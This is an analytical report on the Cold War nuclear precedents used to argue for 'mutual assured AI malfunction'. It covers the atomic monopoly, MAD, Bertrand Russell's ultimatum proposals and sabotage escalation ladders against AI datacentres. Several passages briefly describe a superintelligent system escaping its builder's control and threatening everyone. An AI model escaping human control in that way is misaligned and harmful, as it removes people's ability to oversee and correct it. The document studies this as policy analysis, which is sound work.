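# Nuclear precedents in the case for mutual assured AI malfunction

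## What does the proposal say, and which nuclear episodes does it cite?

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a theory of how powerful states will behave as one of them comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the theory, rivals will sabotage any state's bid for sole control of such a system, and the prospect of sabotage will deter states from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union, and drew on Cold War history to make the prediction plausible and to suggest how states might keep the resulting stand-off calm.

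Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, when the paper came out. Their strategy is for states to compete by building AI into their economies and armed forces, keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors, and use MAIM to deter one another from destabilising projects.

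### The Manhattan Project that the authors oppose

The three authors were answering an existing proposal. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, and all twelve of its members voted for the report in November 2024. The Commission also wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and the secretary of defense to give the AI industry a "DX" rating, which moves a project's orders to the front of its suppliers' queues.

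The commissioners wrote of AGI, while Hendrycks and his co-authors write of superintelligence. These terms are closer than they sound, because the Commission's definition of AGI covers systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two proposals differ more in how they picture the project. The Commission recommends contracts and priority ratings for existing companies, not a secret laboratory in the desert.

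When Hendrycks explained his opposition on the Lawfare podcast, published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he had in mind something closer to the original Manhattan Project. He said nobody could run such a project secretly today, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar datacentre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. He expected rivals to find the attempt extremely escalatory. He also thought that competition between the United States and China had become much closer over the previous year, which undermined a plan that depends on racing far ahead. The secrecy objection has little force against the Commission's version, which was public from the start, but the other two apply fully.

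American policy has since used the language of the Manhattan Project but has not, so far, adopted the plan. The Commission's next report led with a different idea, a single federal body for export controls and sanctions. Its recommendation on the technology race with China, including AI, went into a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission repeated its earlier proposal. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy leads it, and federal agencies have committed over $5 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, quotes the official American comparison with the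 Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". But the 278 projects that the department chose from more than 5,000 applications are in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. The mission is a fairly dispersed science programme, with universities leading most of the projects.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 adopted "super intelligence" as the US government's term for artificial intelligence, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) also treats the phrase as a renaming of AI in general, one that most publications have declined to adopt. The headline of the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it," is therefore probably not an announcement of the bid that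 MAIM is about. The page describes a race for the largest "ecosystem", with global standards and economic and security rewards as the prize. A suspicious foreign government might still take the headline as an announcement of such a bid.

Some scholars think AI policy debates borrow too much from nuclear history. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject the Manhattan Project as a model but still draw on much of the rest of nuclear history.

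### The argument, step by step

Stripped down, the case for MAIM has four steps:

1. If one state alone controls superintelligence, or builds it and loses control of it, every rival is in danger.
2. Rivals have the means to disable the project before it succeeds.
3. They will therefore threaten to disable it.
4. Since every state can foresee this, none makes the bid.

The first step covers two cases. In the first, the builder keeps control of the system. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja expect a state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers to develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. In the worst case, it could neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces and dominate them completely, which the 2025 paper calls a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja add that American assurances of peaceful intent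 would not comfort Russia, and it is hard to disagree. In the second case, the builder loses control and the system threatens everybody, including the builder's allies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents the two cases as a dilemma. A rival government therefore does not have to work out which one will come true before deciding that it wants the project stopped.

How frightening the first case is depends on how fast AI advances, so the first step of the argument includes a forecast about technology. Two critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer estimate that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, and in most technologies a lead of a few months is not decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply relies on what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous research in which many AI systems design the next generation rather than assist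 people. In a rough picture Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues, an AI company with some 200 researchers finds that its system can do AI research well, makes 100,000 copies, and runs each at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months at the start of that process might be impossible to close by the end. If recursion is slower than this or hits a bottleneck, the leader stays a few months ahead and its rivals have much less reason to risk an attack.

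For the second step, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the physical and organisational weakness of today's AI projects. The datacentres that hold the specialised chips are enormous and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily bury them. Most companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A developer could repair these weaknesses, but the repairs would take a long time and slow it down while it is competing on speed.

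The third step moves from what states can do to what they will do. Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis have doubted that governments would have the foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival that races ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to AI's importance as American ones. This is a convincing argument that states would prepare, but a less convincing one that a political leader would decide to use those preparations against a nuclear-armed state.

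In the fourth step, the threat must convince the builder that sabotage is likely and damaging enough to make trying worse than holding back. Hendrycks and his co-authors apply this only to a one-sided bid. On the podcast, Hendrycks said states might let a project go ahead under "more agreeable conditions", with clear sharing of the benefits or some multilateral arrangement, though he placed that much later.

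Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the hostile moves open to a rival as an escalation ladder, an ordered list running from mild to severe. It has five rungs:

1. espionage
2. covert sabotage
3. overt cyberattacks
4. kinetic (that is, physical) attacks on datacentres
5. broader hostilities

They call an attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, whether by covert sabotage or military strike, a "maiming attack". Hendrycks thinks the less escalatory options would be enough, and told Frazier and colleagues that physical strikes would be "pretty needless".

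### Four terms from nuclear strategy

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. A leader who considers a surprise attack must then expect to lose his own country as well. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, because the threat of retaliation, rather than any physical obstacle, holds the leader back. Deterrence by denial instead discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed.

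MAD depends on second-strike capability, the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate. Missiles on submarines are the standard example, because an attacker cannot find them. If one side lost this capability, the other might be able to strike first and survive, and both would know this in a crisis. Superintelligence could directly affect the nuclear balance by removing this capability. Hendrycks's examples in the podcast are AI that makes the oceans transparent, exposing submarines, AI that tracks mobile launchers on land, and AI that designs a missile defence good enough to stop a weakened retaliation. Any of these would give a state, without new nuclear weapons, part of the strategic monopoly described as a danger in the first step of the argument.

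A preventive attack, such as bombing a factory that will build bombers in three years' time, aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. A preemptive attack, such as bombing an airfield where enemy bombers are fuelling for a raid, comes when a state believes that its enemy is about to strike. Lawyers and strategists have generally judged preemption more leniently, because the attacker has so little choice left. The MAIM literature uses both words. The 2025 paper uses the term "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They reason that a rival on the verge of sole superintelligence is already an imminent threat to other states' existence. But that rival is about to gain a capability, not necessarily to attack. On the usual definitions, a maiming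 attack would be preventive unless the builder were also about to use its system against someone, and the most relevant historical cases are cases of prevention.

### The nuclear precedents

Hendrycks and colleagues use seven nuclear episodes or practices to support their argument for MAIM. They also mention the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an example of high control. The last column of the table shows whether each precedent supports a prediction about how states behave or advice about what they should do.

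| Precedent | What happened, in brief | Its job in the argument | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| American monopoly gives way to MAD | Only the United States had atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949; later each superpower could destroy the other | Suggests that rivals do not accept one state's dominance for long, and that shared vulnerability can follow | Prediction |
| Bertrand Russell | The British philosopher urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted | Illustrates how a coming shift in power can win even a famous peace campaigner over to preventive threats | Prediction |
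| The Chinese programme, early 1960s | American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it had a bomb | Indicates that a great power will think about striking a rival's project early | Prediction |
| Stuxnet | A computer worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme | Serves as the model for covert sabotage, the second rung of the ladder | Prediction |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences | Offers a precedent for staying open to attack on purpose, and so for not hardening AI projects against sabotage | Advice |
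| Remote missile silos | Planners put land-based missiles far from large cities | Supports building datacentres away from cities, so that an attack on one kills few people | Advice |
| Open Skies | Treaty members let one another fly unarmed observation flights over their territory | Supports inspection and openness between rival AI projects | Advice |

The four predictive precedents differ in how well they support the proposal. Stuxnet is the only one in which a state attacked a rival's programme, and its target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Russell was a philosopher with no power to order an attack, and the United States left the Chinese facilities alone. Those two episodes are good evidence that intelligent people, some of them in government, consider preventive action when they see a rival gaining power. They are weaker evidence that states will carry it out. The shift from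 the American monopoly to MAD is also an imperfect precedent, since the Soviet Union ended the monopoly by building its own bomb, whereas MAIM requires rivals to stop the leader's project.

When a nuclear precedent is used as advice, the question is whether the same arrangement would have the same effect on AI. Hendrycks has been fairly loose about which parallel he draws. When discussing where to put datacentres, for instance, he offered Frazier and colleagues a different nuclear idea from the silos, "city avoidance", which is the practice of aiming missiles at military bases in preference to cities. He wanted sabotage of AI to be "more surgical" in the same way, and worried that disabling a power plant that also serves a city would provoke far more anger than the attacker intended.

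### A prediction and a set of recommendations

Hendrycks's later remarks suggest that the case for MAIM depends less on these parallels than the name implies. He told the podcast that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that AI would not simply repeat nuclear history. Six months later Hendrycks and Khoja called the parallel "pedagogical" and based the case for MAIM on features peculiar to AI. They find it unhelpful to test MAIM against MAD's assumptions, which they say include rationality and a secure second strike, because MAD has lasted even though reality strained those assumptions. That is a fair defence against anyone who thinks MAIM must fail wherever it differs from MAD, but it does not cover the other precedents. Russell, the Chinese programme and Stuxnet bear on how states treat a rival's dangerous project, and if that record counted against MAIM, calling the comparison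 with MAD a teaching device would not answer the objection.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe MAIM sometimes as present and sometimes as future. Their abstract says that it "already describes" the strategic position of AI superpowers, but a question-and-answer section at the end of the paper says that it "may soon exist". Within weeks of publication, Hendrycks told a podcast host that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and was not claiming that China was currently talking about anything of the sort. The first version is the hardest to defend, because a government that has never considered the threat cannot be deterred by it. The abstract's claim can be defended if it means only that AI projects are already easy to sabotage, whether or not anyone has recognized the implications, but that is just the second of the four steps. The weaker versions are forecasts that depend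 on leaders coming to take superintelligence as seriously as Hendrycks and his colleagues do.

Besides the prediction, Hendrycks and Khoja list the proposal's advice to states: clarify the escalation ladder, tie threats of disruption to concrete national security interests, hold talks with each other about red lines (thresholds that trigger a response if crossed), avoid hardening projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, and build up transparency and verification. They complain that critics confuse the prediction with the advice, and blame MAIM's proposals for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety presents the paper as advice, demanding that "policymakers must put this strategy into action".

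The paper states that it does not advocate attacks on AI projects. This is consistent with its other recommendations, but it does not rule out preparing for such attacks. On the podcast, Hendrycks wanted the United States to improve its spying on foreign AI programmes and develop cyberattacks against datacentres and the power plants around them, so that its threat would be credible. Supporters of nuclear deterrence similarly favour keeping an arsenal while hoping that nobody will ever fire it.

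Whether the advice is good depends heavily on whether the prediction is true. If rival states are going to threaten each other's projects whatever anyone recommends, then agreed red lines and remote datacentres make a bad situation safer and are hard to object to. But if most governments would otherwise have watched a rival's project with alarm and done little, then preparing attacks and announcing the conditions for their use creates a new danger. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that the threats will come anyway, writing that escalation over superintelligence is "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate.

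## How did the American atomic monopoly give way to mutual assured destruction?

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their account of MAIM with two sentences on the early nuclear age. They write that one nation's pursuit of a monopoly "eventually gave way" to MAD, and that as arsenals grew, nations came to accept that a bold attempt to dominate everyone else risked drawing a preemptive strike. The first claim is true but leaves out that the change took nearly twenty years. The second is much harder to reconcile with what the superpowers did.

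### Four years alone, then a long lead

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Its stockpile held only two bombs for that year, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, earlier than most American forecasters had expected.

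The United States still led, as the table shows. Its Soviet figures come from Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who for many years kept the standard public count of the world's nuclear weapons. The Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reproduces their yearly series in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The American figures up to 1961 are official, and the 1967 figure, the all-time peak, comes from the US Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010).

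| Year | US warheads | Total US yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads (estimate) | US warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 | 60 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 120 | 10 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 | 12 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 660 | 8 |
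| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 | 12 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 2,471 | 9 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | 8,339 | 4 |

The Soviet column is less certain than the American one. Russia has released very little about the size of its stockpile, so outsiders have to estimate it (Kristensen and Norris, 2013, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*). The series that CNDP reproduces also puts the early American stockpile higher than the government does, at 6 weapons in 1945 and 235 in 1949. The official numbers are the better guide to the American stockpile, but both series show that the United States had a tiny arsenal for most of its monopoly and a huge advantage for more than a decade afterwards.

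The jump in total yield in the mid-1950s comes from the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The United States first tested a full-scale fusion device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. These weapons made the ratio in the last column less important, because a country that can deliver a few hundred of them does not need to match its rival's thousands.

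The Soviet Union's weakness was in delivering its bombs. In 1950 a Soviet bomber could reach the United States only on a one-way mission. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* dates Soviet aircraft capable of the trip to 1954 and the first test of an intercontinental ballistic missile to 1957. The Soviet Union still had only a few dozen such missiles during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

### How Moscow answered the monopoly

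On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government set up a special committee under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, to build an atomic bomb as fast as possible. The existing bomb project had been small, but it now took priority over almost everything else in a country wrecked by the war.

The military history site Weapons and Warfare attributes the Soviets' quick progress to their hard work, well-placed spies, and the full description that American scientists had published of their own methods. The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project with the British team. He passed on so much about the plutonium bomb that the first Soviet weapon was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But the Soviets still had to produce their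 own plutonium, and finding uranium and building reactors took most of the four years.

Until the Soviet bomb was ready, Stalin relied on his army. Soviet troops stood in the middle of Germany, and Western planners doubted that their forces could stop them short of the English Channel. If American bombers attacked Soviet cities, the Red Army could respond by taking Western Europe. Stalin also spent heavily on radar and jet fighters to shoot bombers down. So even without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union had some means of deterring an American attack, both by punishment, through the threat to Europe, and by denial, through its air defences.

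There is no sign that the Soviet Union threatened to sabotage the American nuclear programme, or that fear of such a threat slowed American bomb production. This is striking because the Soviet Union had agents inside the Los Alamos laboratory who were well placed to commit sabotage. It used them to copy the bomb instead. Sabotage would have risked exposing the agents, who could then have passed on no more information.

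A government with a spy in an AI company would face the same choice between theft and sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an escalation ladder puts the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, on the same rung as covert attacks on training runs. But stolen weights help a laggard catch up, while a spoiled training run only slows the leader down. The Soviet Union in the 1940s wanted to catch up, and a present-day government might reason the same way.

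The comparison is a bit unfair to the case for MAIM, though. The Soviet Union and the United States were allies until the war ended, and by the time they were open rivals the Americans already knew how to build the bomb, so sabotage could no longer have prevented the monopoly. Soviet bombers also could not have reached the plants in Tennessee and Washington state and returned, whereas hackers can in principle reach a datacentre from anywhere. Soviet behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a state with better means would hold back, and no evidence that it would attack.

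### Why the monopoly brought so little control

The United States rarely got its way during the four years when it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and cut off the land routes to West Berlin that June. It also rejected the Baruch Plan. Weapons and Warfare calls the American offer generous in the circumstances, but explains that Moscow saw it as a way to obstruct the Soviet programme early while leaving the Americans the option of ultimately keeping their own arsenal.

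Part of the reason is that the American atomic arsenal was weak. In April 1947 President Truman learned from a report on the stockpile that none of its weapons was assembled, and few bombers could carry them anyway. In May 1949 a committee set up by the American military chiefs estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union or keep its army out of Western Europe. Stalin probably had some idea of how weak the arsenal was, since Fuchs had also reported how fast the Americans were producing the material for bombs.

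The bomb was also out of proportion to the disputes. A threat to destroy Moscow over who should govern Poland would have been hard to believe, and American leaders did not seriously make one. Stalin decided that any sign of fear would invite more pressure, and his diplomats deliberately belittled the bomb.

The monopoly may still have restrained the Soviet Union somewhat. During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29s, the type of plane that had bombed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain. Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes supplying the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months. Some American officials concluded that atomic diplomacy had worked. But the B-29s in Britain had not been adapted to carry atomic bombs, and the airlift's success is enough to explain why Stalin gave up. At most, the bomb helped the United States defend a position it already held.

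This matters for MAIM because the theory starts from the danger of a strategic monopoly, and the atomic monopoly did not amount to one. Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable answer. They expect superintelligence to keep producing new weapons, and they think its sole owner might overwhelm rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Such an owner might take only months to solve the problems that held the Americans back, including delivery and defence. But it would still have to manufacture whatever its AI designed, and manufacturing was the weakest part of the American monopoly. The United States had only 13 bombs two years after Hiroshima, despite having the largest industrial economy in the world.

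In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also doubt that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which they define as the ability to get its way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to something short of an unacceptable disaster. They think this would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and that it is "not at all clear" that these can. They add that foreign governments might still be extremely worried, and that the worry alone could start a war. The Soviet Union, which had good reason for similar worries after 1945, built its own atomic bomb.

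### From superiority to assured destruction

After the Soviet test, the United States tried to stay ahead. Within months Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and a review of American policy recommended a large military buildup. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced that it would answer communist aggression with "massive retaliation", a threat that made sense only while the United States could do far more damage than it would suffer.

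In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) blames the growth of the arsenal partly on rivalry between the American armed services and partly on a belief that technical superiority would bring security. An army general told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that the army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance, and Norris concludes that the United States could neither keep its superiority nor take advantage of it.

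Between 1950 and 1960, the United States went from 299 nuclear warheads to 18,638, and some American officers openly discussed whether to strike first. If any state has made a "bold attempt to dominate all opposition" with nuclear weapons, it was the United States in that decade. *Superintelligence Strategy* implies that this should have risked a preemptive strike, but the Soviet Union kept building its own arsenal instead of attacking.

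Hendrycks and his co-authors may mean something narrower. A state preparing a surprise attack to destroy its rival's nuclear forces would have had to worry that the rival would notice and fire first, and both sides did fear this in crises. But in that case the rival would be reacting to preparations for an attack. MAIM depends on rivals reacting much earlier, while a state is still building a capability, and in the 1950s the Soviet Union reacted to that kind of buildup by adding more weapons of its own.

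Mutual deterrence became robust when both sides had forces that could survive a first strike. The United States built such forces first. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 American intercontinental missiles in 1959 and 627 in 1963. The first American submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and submarine-launched missiles increased from 34 that year to 168 in 1963. The Soviet Union followed in the second half of the 1960s, with large numbers of missiles in hardened silos and, from the end of the decade, modern missile submarines on patrol.

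"Assured destruction" began as a way of deciding how many nuclear weapons to buy. Robert McNamara was the American secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, and the armed services always wanted more than he had approved. The head of the air force's bomber and missile command suggested 10,000 Minuteman missiles to President Kennedy, according to Norris, and McNamara settled on 1,000. He needed a standard to justify a limit, and he chose the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still inflict a fixed amount of damage on the Soviet Union.

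In 1965 McNamara told Congress that destroying a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. By 1968 he had lowered the figures to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. Diminishing returns strongly influenced these figures. McNamara's analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30 per cent of the population and destroy about three quarters of Soviet industry. With 800 warheads, deaths would rise to roughly 39 per cent, but the damage to industry would hardly change because most of the factories worth hitting would already have been destroyed. The calculation shows where extra warheads stop adding much damage, but not how much damage a Soviet leader would be willing to risk, so Norris's view that every official figure for the size of the force was "arbitrary"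 seems fair.

McNamara's standard concerned only what the United States could do. American officials came to recognise that the destruction would be mutual, and not all of them liked it. In a speech in September 1967, McNamara acknowledged that each superpower now had a credible second-strike capability against the other. Two years later Donald Brennan, an American strategist who wanted missile defences, popularised the phrase "mutual assured destruction" because he thought the acronym MAD suited the policy. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) puts Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy in a "pre-MAD" period and dates the assured destruction phase of American strategy to 1964–1973, beginning some fifteen years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

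Even then, it is doubtful that nations "accepted" the situation. Njolstad titles his conclusion "A continuous search for superiority". Leaders in both capitals kept looking for a way out of mutual vulnerability, through better weapons or new plans for using them, long after the forces that created it were in place. Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, much as MAD "once restrained the nuclear arms race". That restraint is hard to see in the warhead totals. In the series that CNDP reproduces, the Soviet stockpile grew from 6,129 warheads in 1965 to 45,000 in 1986, passing the American one in 1978. Treaties did cap some kinds of weapon, and MAD may well have kept the superpowers from using what they had. But AI deterrence that worked as MAD did would leave both sides building rapidly, which is what MAIM is supposed to stop.

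The historical record supports the case for MAIM better on one point, since deterrence of some sort existed well before MAD. At the time of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had about eight warheads for every Soviet one, and Norris thinks the world was lucky that the crisis came while only one side had mature nuclear forces. Yet Kennedy was extremely cautious, since even a few Soviet warheads on American cities would have been a catastrophe. In the 1940s, the Red Army had already given Moscow leverage over Washington without any nuclear weapons. A weaker state can apparently deter a stronger one with whatever it has. This supports the top of the MAIM escalation ladder, where states threaten things unrelated to AI, better than it supports the rungs about sabotage. In both cases, though, the threat discouraged an attack without discouraging the Americans from building bombs.

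### Would there be time to catch up?

The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by building its own bomb, but the threats in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) must work before anyone has superintelligence. The nuclear equivalent would have been a threat that stopped the Manhattan Project before it produced a bomb. Soviet intelligence knew a good deal about the project, but nobody deterred the Americans from finishing it.

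Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". The Soviet Union resented its nuclear disadvantage and worked hard to end it, but lived with it for nearly twenty years without attacking the United States. A Chinese or Russian government that found itself behind in AI could also get through a frightening few years without attacking, while stealing what it can, spending heavily, and relying on its other forces.

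Hendrycks and colleagues' best answer is that an intelligence recursion would not allow those years. They calculate that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into one year. The state that started first might then keep its advantage for years or indefinitely, even if progress never became explosive. Stalin could wait until 1949 because the Americans did not become unbeatable in the meantime. A government that waited four years during a tenfold speed-up would give its rival the equivalent of forty years of progress. It would therefore have to act early or not at all, as MAIM predicts.

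This is a serious reply, but speed alone would not make a lead permanent. Suppose that two states have similar chips and know similar methods, and that one begins its recursion three months before the other. At a tenfold speed-up, the leader is two and a half years ahead, measured in today's progress, by the time the follower starts. But the follower then speeds up too, and reaches each new capability three months after the leader does. The lead could become permanent if the leader also had far more chips, kept a crucial method secret, or used its three months to stop the follower's project. The last of these is the most worrying, and the United States did not do it to the Soviet Union during its four-year atomic monopoly.

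Rivals' behavior will depend on which of these stories they believe. Patell and Guest accept that a small lead in AI could compound into a much larger one. But they add that a foreign government might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten another country's survival. The foreign government might also expect the advantage to be temporary because it would catch up in AI or find another source of strength. Each of these doubts strengthens the case for waiting over attacking a nuclear-armed state. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion on how likely a preventive attack is.

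The reply also undermines the use of the nuclear precedent. If recursion is slow, the atomic monopoly is a fairly good guide to AI, and it suggests that rivals will try to catch up. If recursion is too fast for rivals to catch up, the case for sabotage rests on a forecast about AI research, and the shift from monopoly to MAD gives it little support.

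## Why was preventive war against the Soviet Union proposed and rejected?

During the American atomic monopoly and for several years afterwards, some people in the West wanted to exploit the American advantage before it disappeared. Hendrycks and colleagues say the philosopher Bertrand Russell "proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise". Their source, *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994) by the American philosopher Perkins, only partly supports this. Perkins found that Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In public, Russell never called for an attack unless the Soviet Union had first been offered international control.

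The rest of their sentence is slightly inaccurate too. They call Russell a staunch pacifist, but his pacifism allowed for exceptions, as Blitz explains in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* Russell opposed the First World War and supported the Second. His main aim was to create a world government with its own armed force, not to hold the Soviet Union down, and the United States would have had to give up its bombs as well.

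### What Russell asked for

Russell's position moved with events, as these statements show. Perkins and Blitz quote all of them.

| Date | Occasion | What Russell proposed | How he expected Moscow to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Letter to a friend, Gamel Brenan | Nothing: he thought only an American war on Russia could save the world, but "should not dream of advocating" it | – |
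| October 1945 | Article in *Cavalcade*, a popular magazine | A confederation of nations that the Soviet Union must join or face war | Possibly by giving way after some hesitation |
| December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | A similar ultimatum from a strong Western alliance | Probably by giving way |
| March 1948 | Article in *The New Leader* | An ultimatum | "No opinion" |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | War, if necessary, to end communism and set up a world government | By refusing to yield without war |
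| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School, London | A stronger Western alliance | With luck, by seeing that it could not win a war |
| September 1949 | Article in *The New Leader* | Insistence on international control, "even to the point of war" | By becoming more amenable once Western strength was obvious |

Russell's letter to Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, is the most damaging. Russell told him that a war would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but would still be worth fighting. An ultimatum from someone who expects a refusal is hard to distinguish from a decision to attack. Perkins defends Russell on most points, but calls the doctrine in this letter morally offensive.

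The Westminster talk caused more trouble at the time. When asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, Russell answered that if Soviet aggression continued, the West could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards with frightful losses, or submit. He said the choice between the two wars was clear. Newspapers reported that he wanted an immediate attack. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became chancellor of the exchequer, also remembered Russell wanting an immediate attack when he recalled the talk half a century later.

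Blitz suggests that Lawson had forgotten the "if", which Russell considered important enough to italicise before publication. But Lawson argued, with some justification, that Russell expected the aggression to continue. Russell had written in April 1948 that he expected a war. By then his "if" left much less hope of peace than it had in 1945.

### An ultimatum or an attack?

Scholars disagree about what to call Russell's proposal. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, describes the *Cavalcade* article as a "fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war", because the ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only its right to arm and make war, and could have kept socialism. He also gives Russell credit for expecting the threat to work. His *Response to Lackey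 on "Conditional Preventive War"* again calls the conditional policy less morally offensive than a plain call for war.

Lackey's *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* (1996) rejects that defence. He writes that a man who resolves to murder the next girl he meets in a polka-dot dress is no less wicked because he thinks he is unlikely to meet one. He adds that Russell had very little information about how Stalin would react.

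Lackey's best argument is that Russell was recommending either a bluff that would fail or a commitment to mass killing. Stalin would have given way only if he believed that President Truman meant the threat, and Lackey suspects that only a public, irrevocable commitment would have convinced him. Anyone who recommends threatening AI projects faces a similar choice, although a commitment to disable datacentres is much less terrible than a commitment to bomb Moscow.

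Blitz denies that Russell advocated preventive war. He thinks Russell proposed a "conditional threat of war" to keep the peace, much as a police officer might threaten a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession. In *Russell and Preventive War*, his answer to Blitz, Perkins objects that this makes a threat sound like the worst the Russians faced, when the West would have gone to war if they had refused. Russell supported this reading when he told the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz accepts a tighter wording but still wants a separate decision before any fighting starts, in case circumstances have changed since the threat.

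Much of this dispute is about labels, since Perkins and Blitz agree that Russell wanted an ultimatum and accepted that it might lead to war. This makes him a closer precedent for MAIM than Hendrycks and colleagues' description of him suggests, because he wanted a threat that would stop a rival from acquiring a decisive weapon and hoped that nobody would have to carry it out. But he is a poor example of someone who wanted to attack a rising power without warning.

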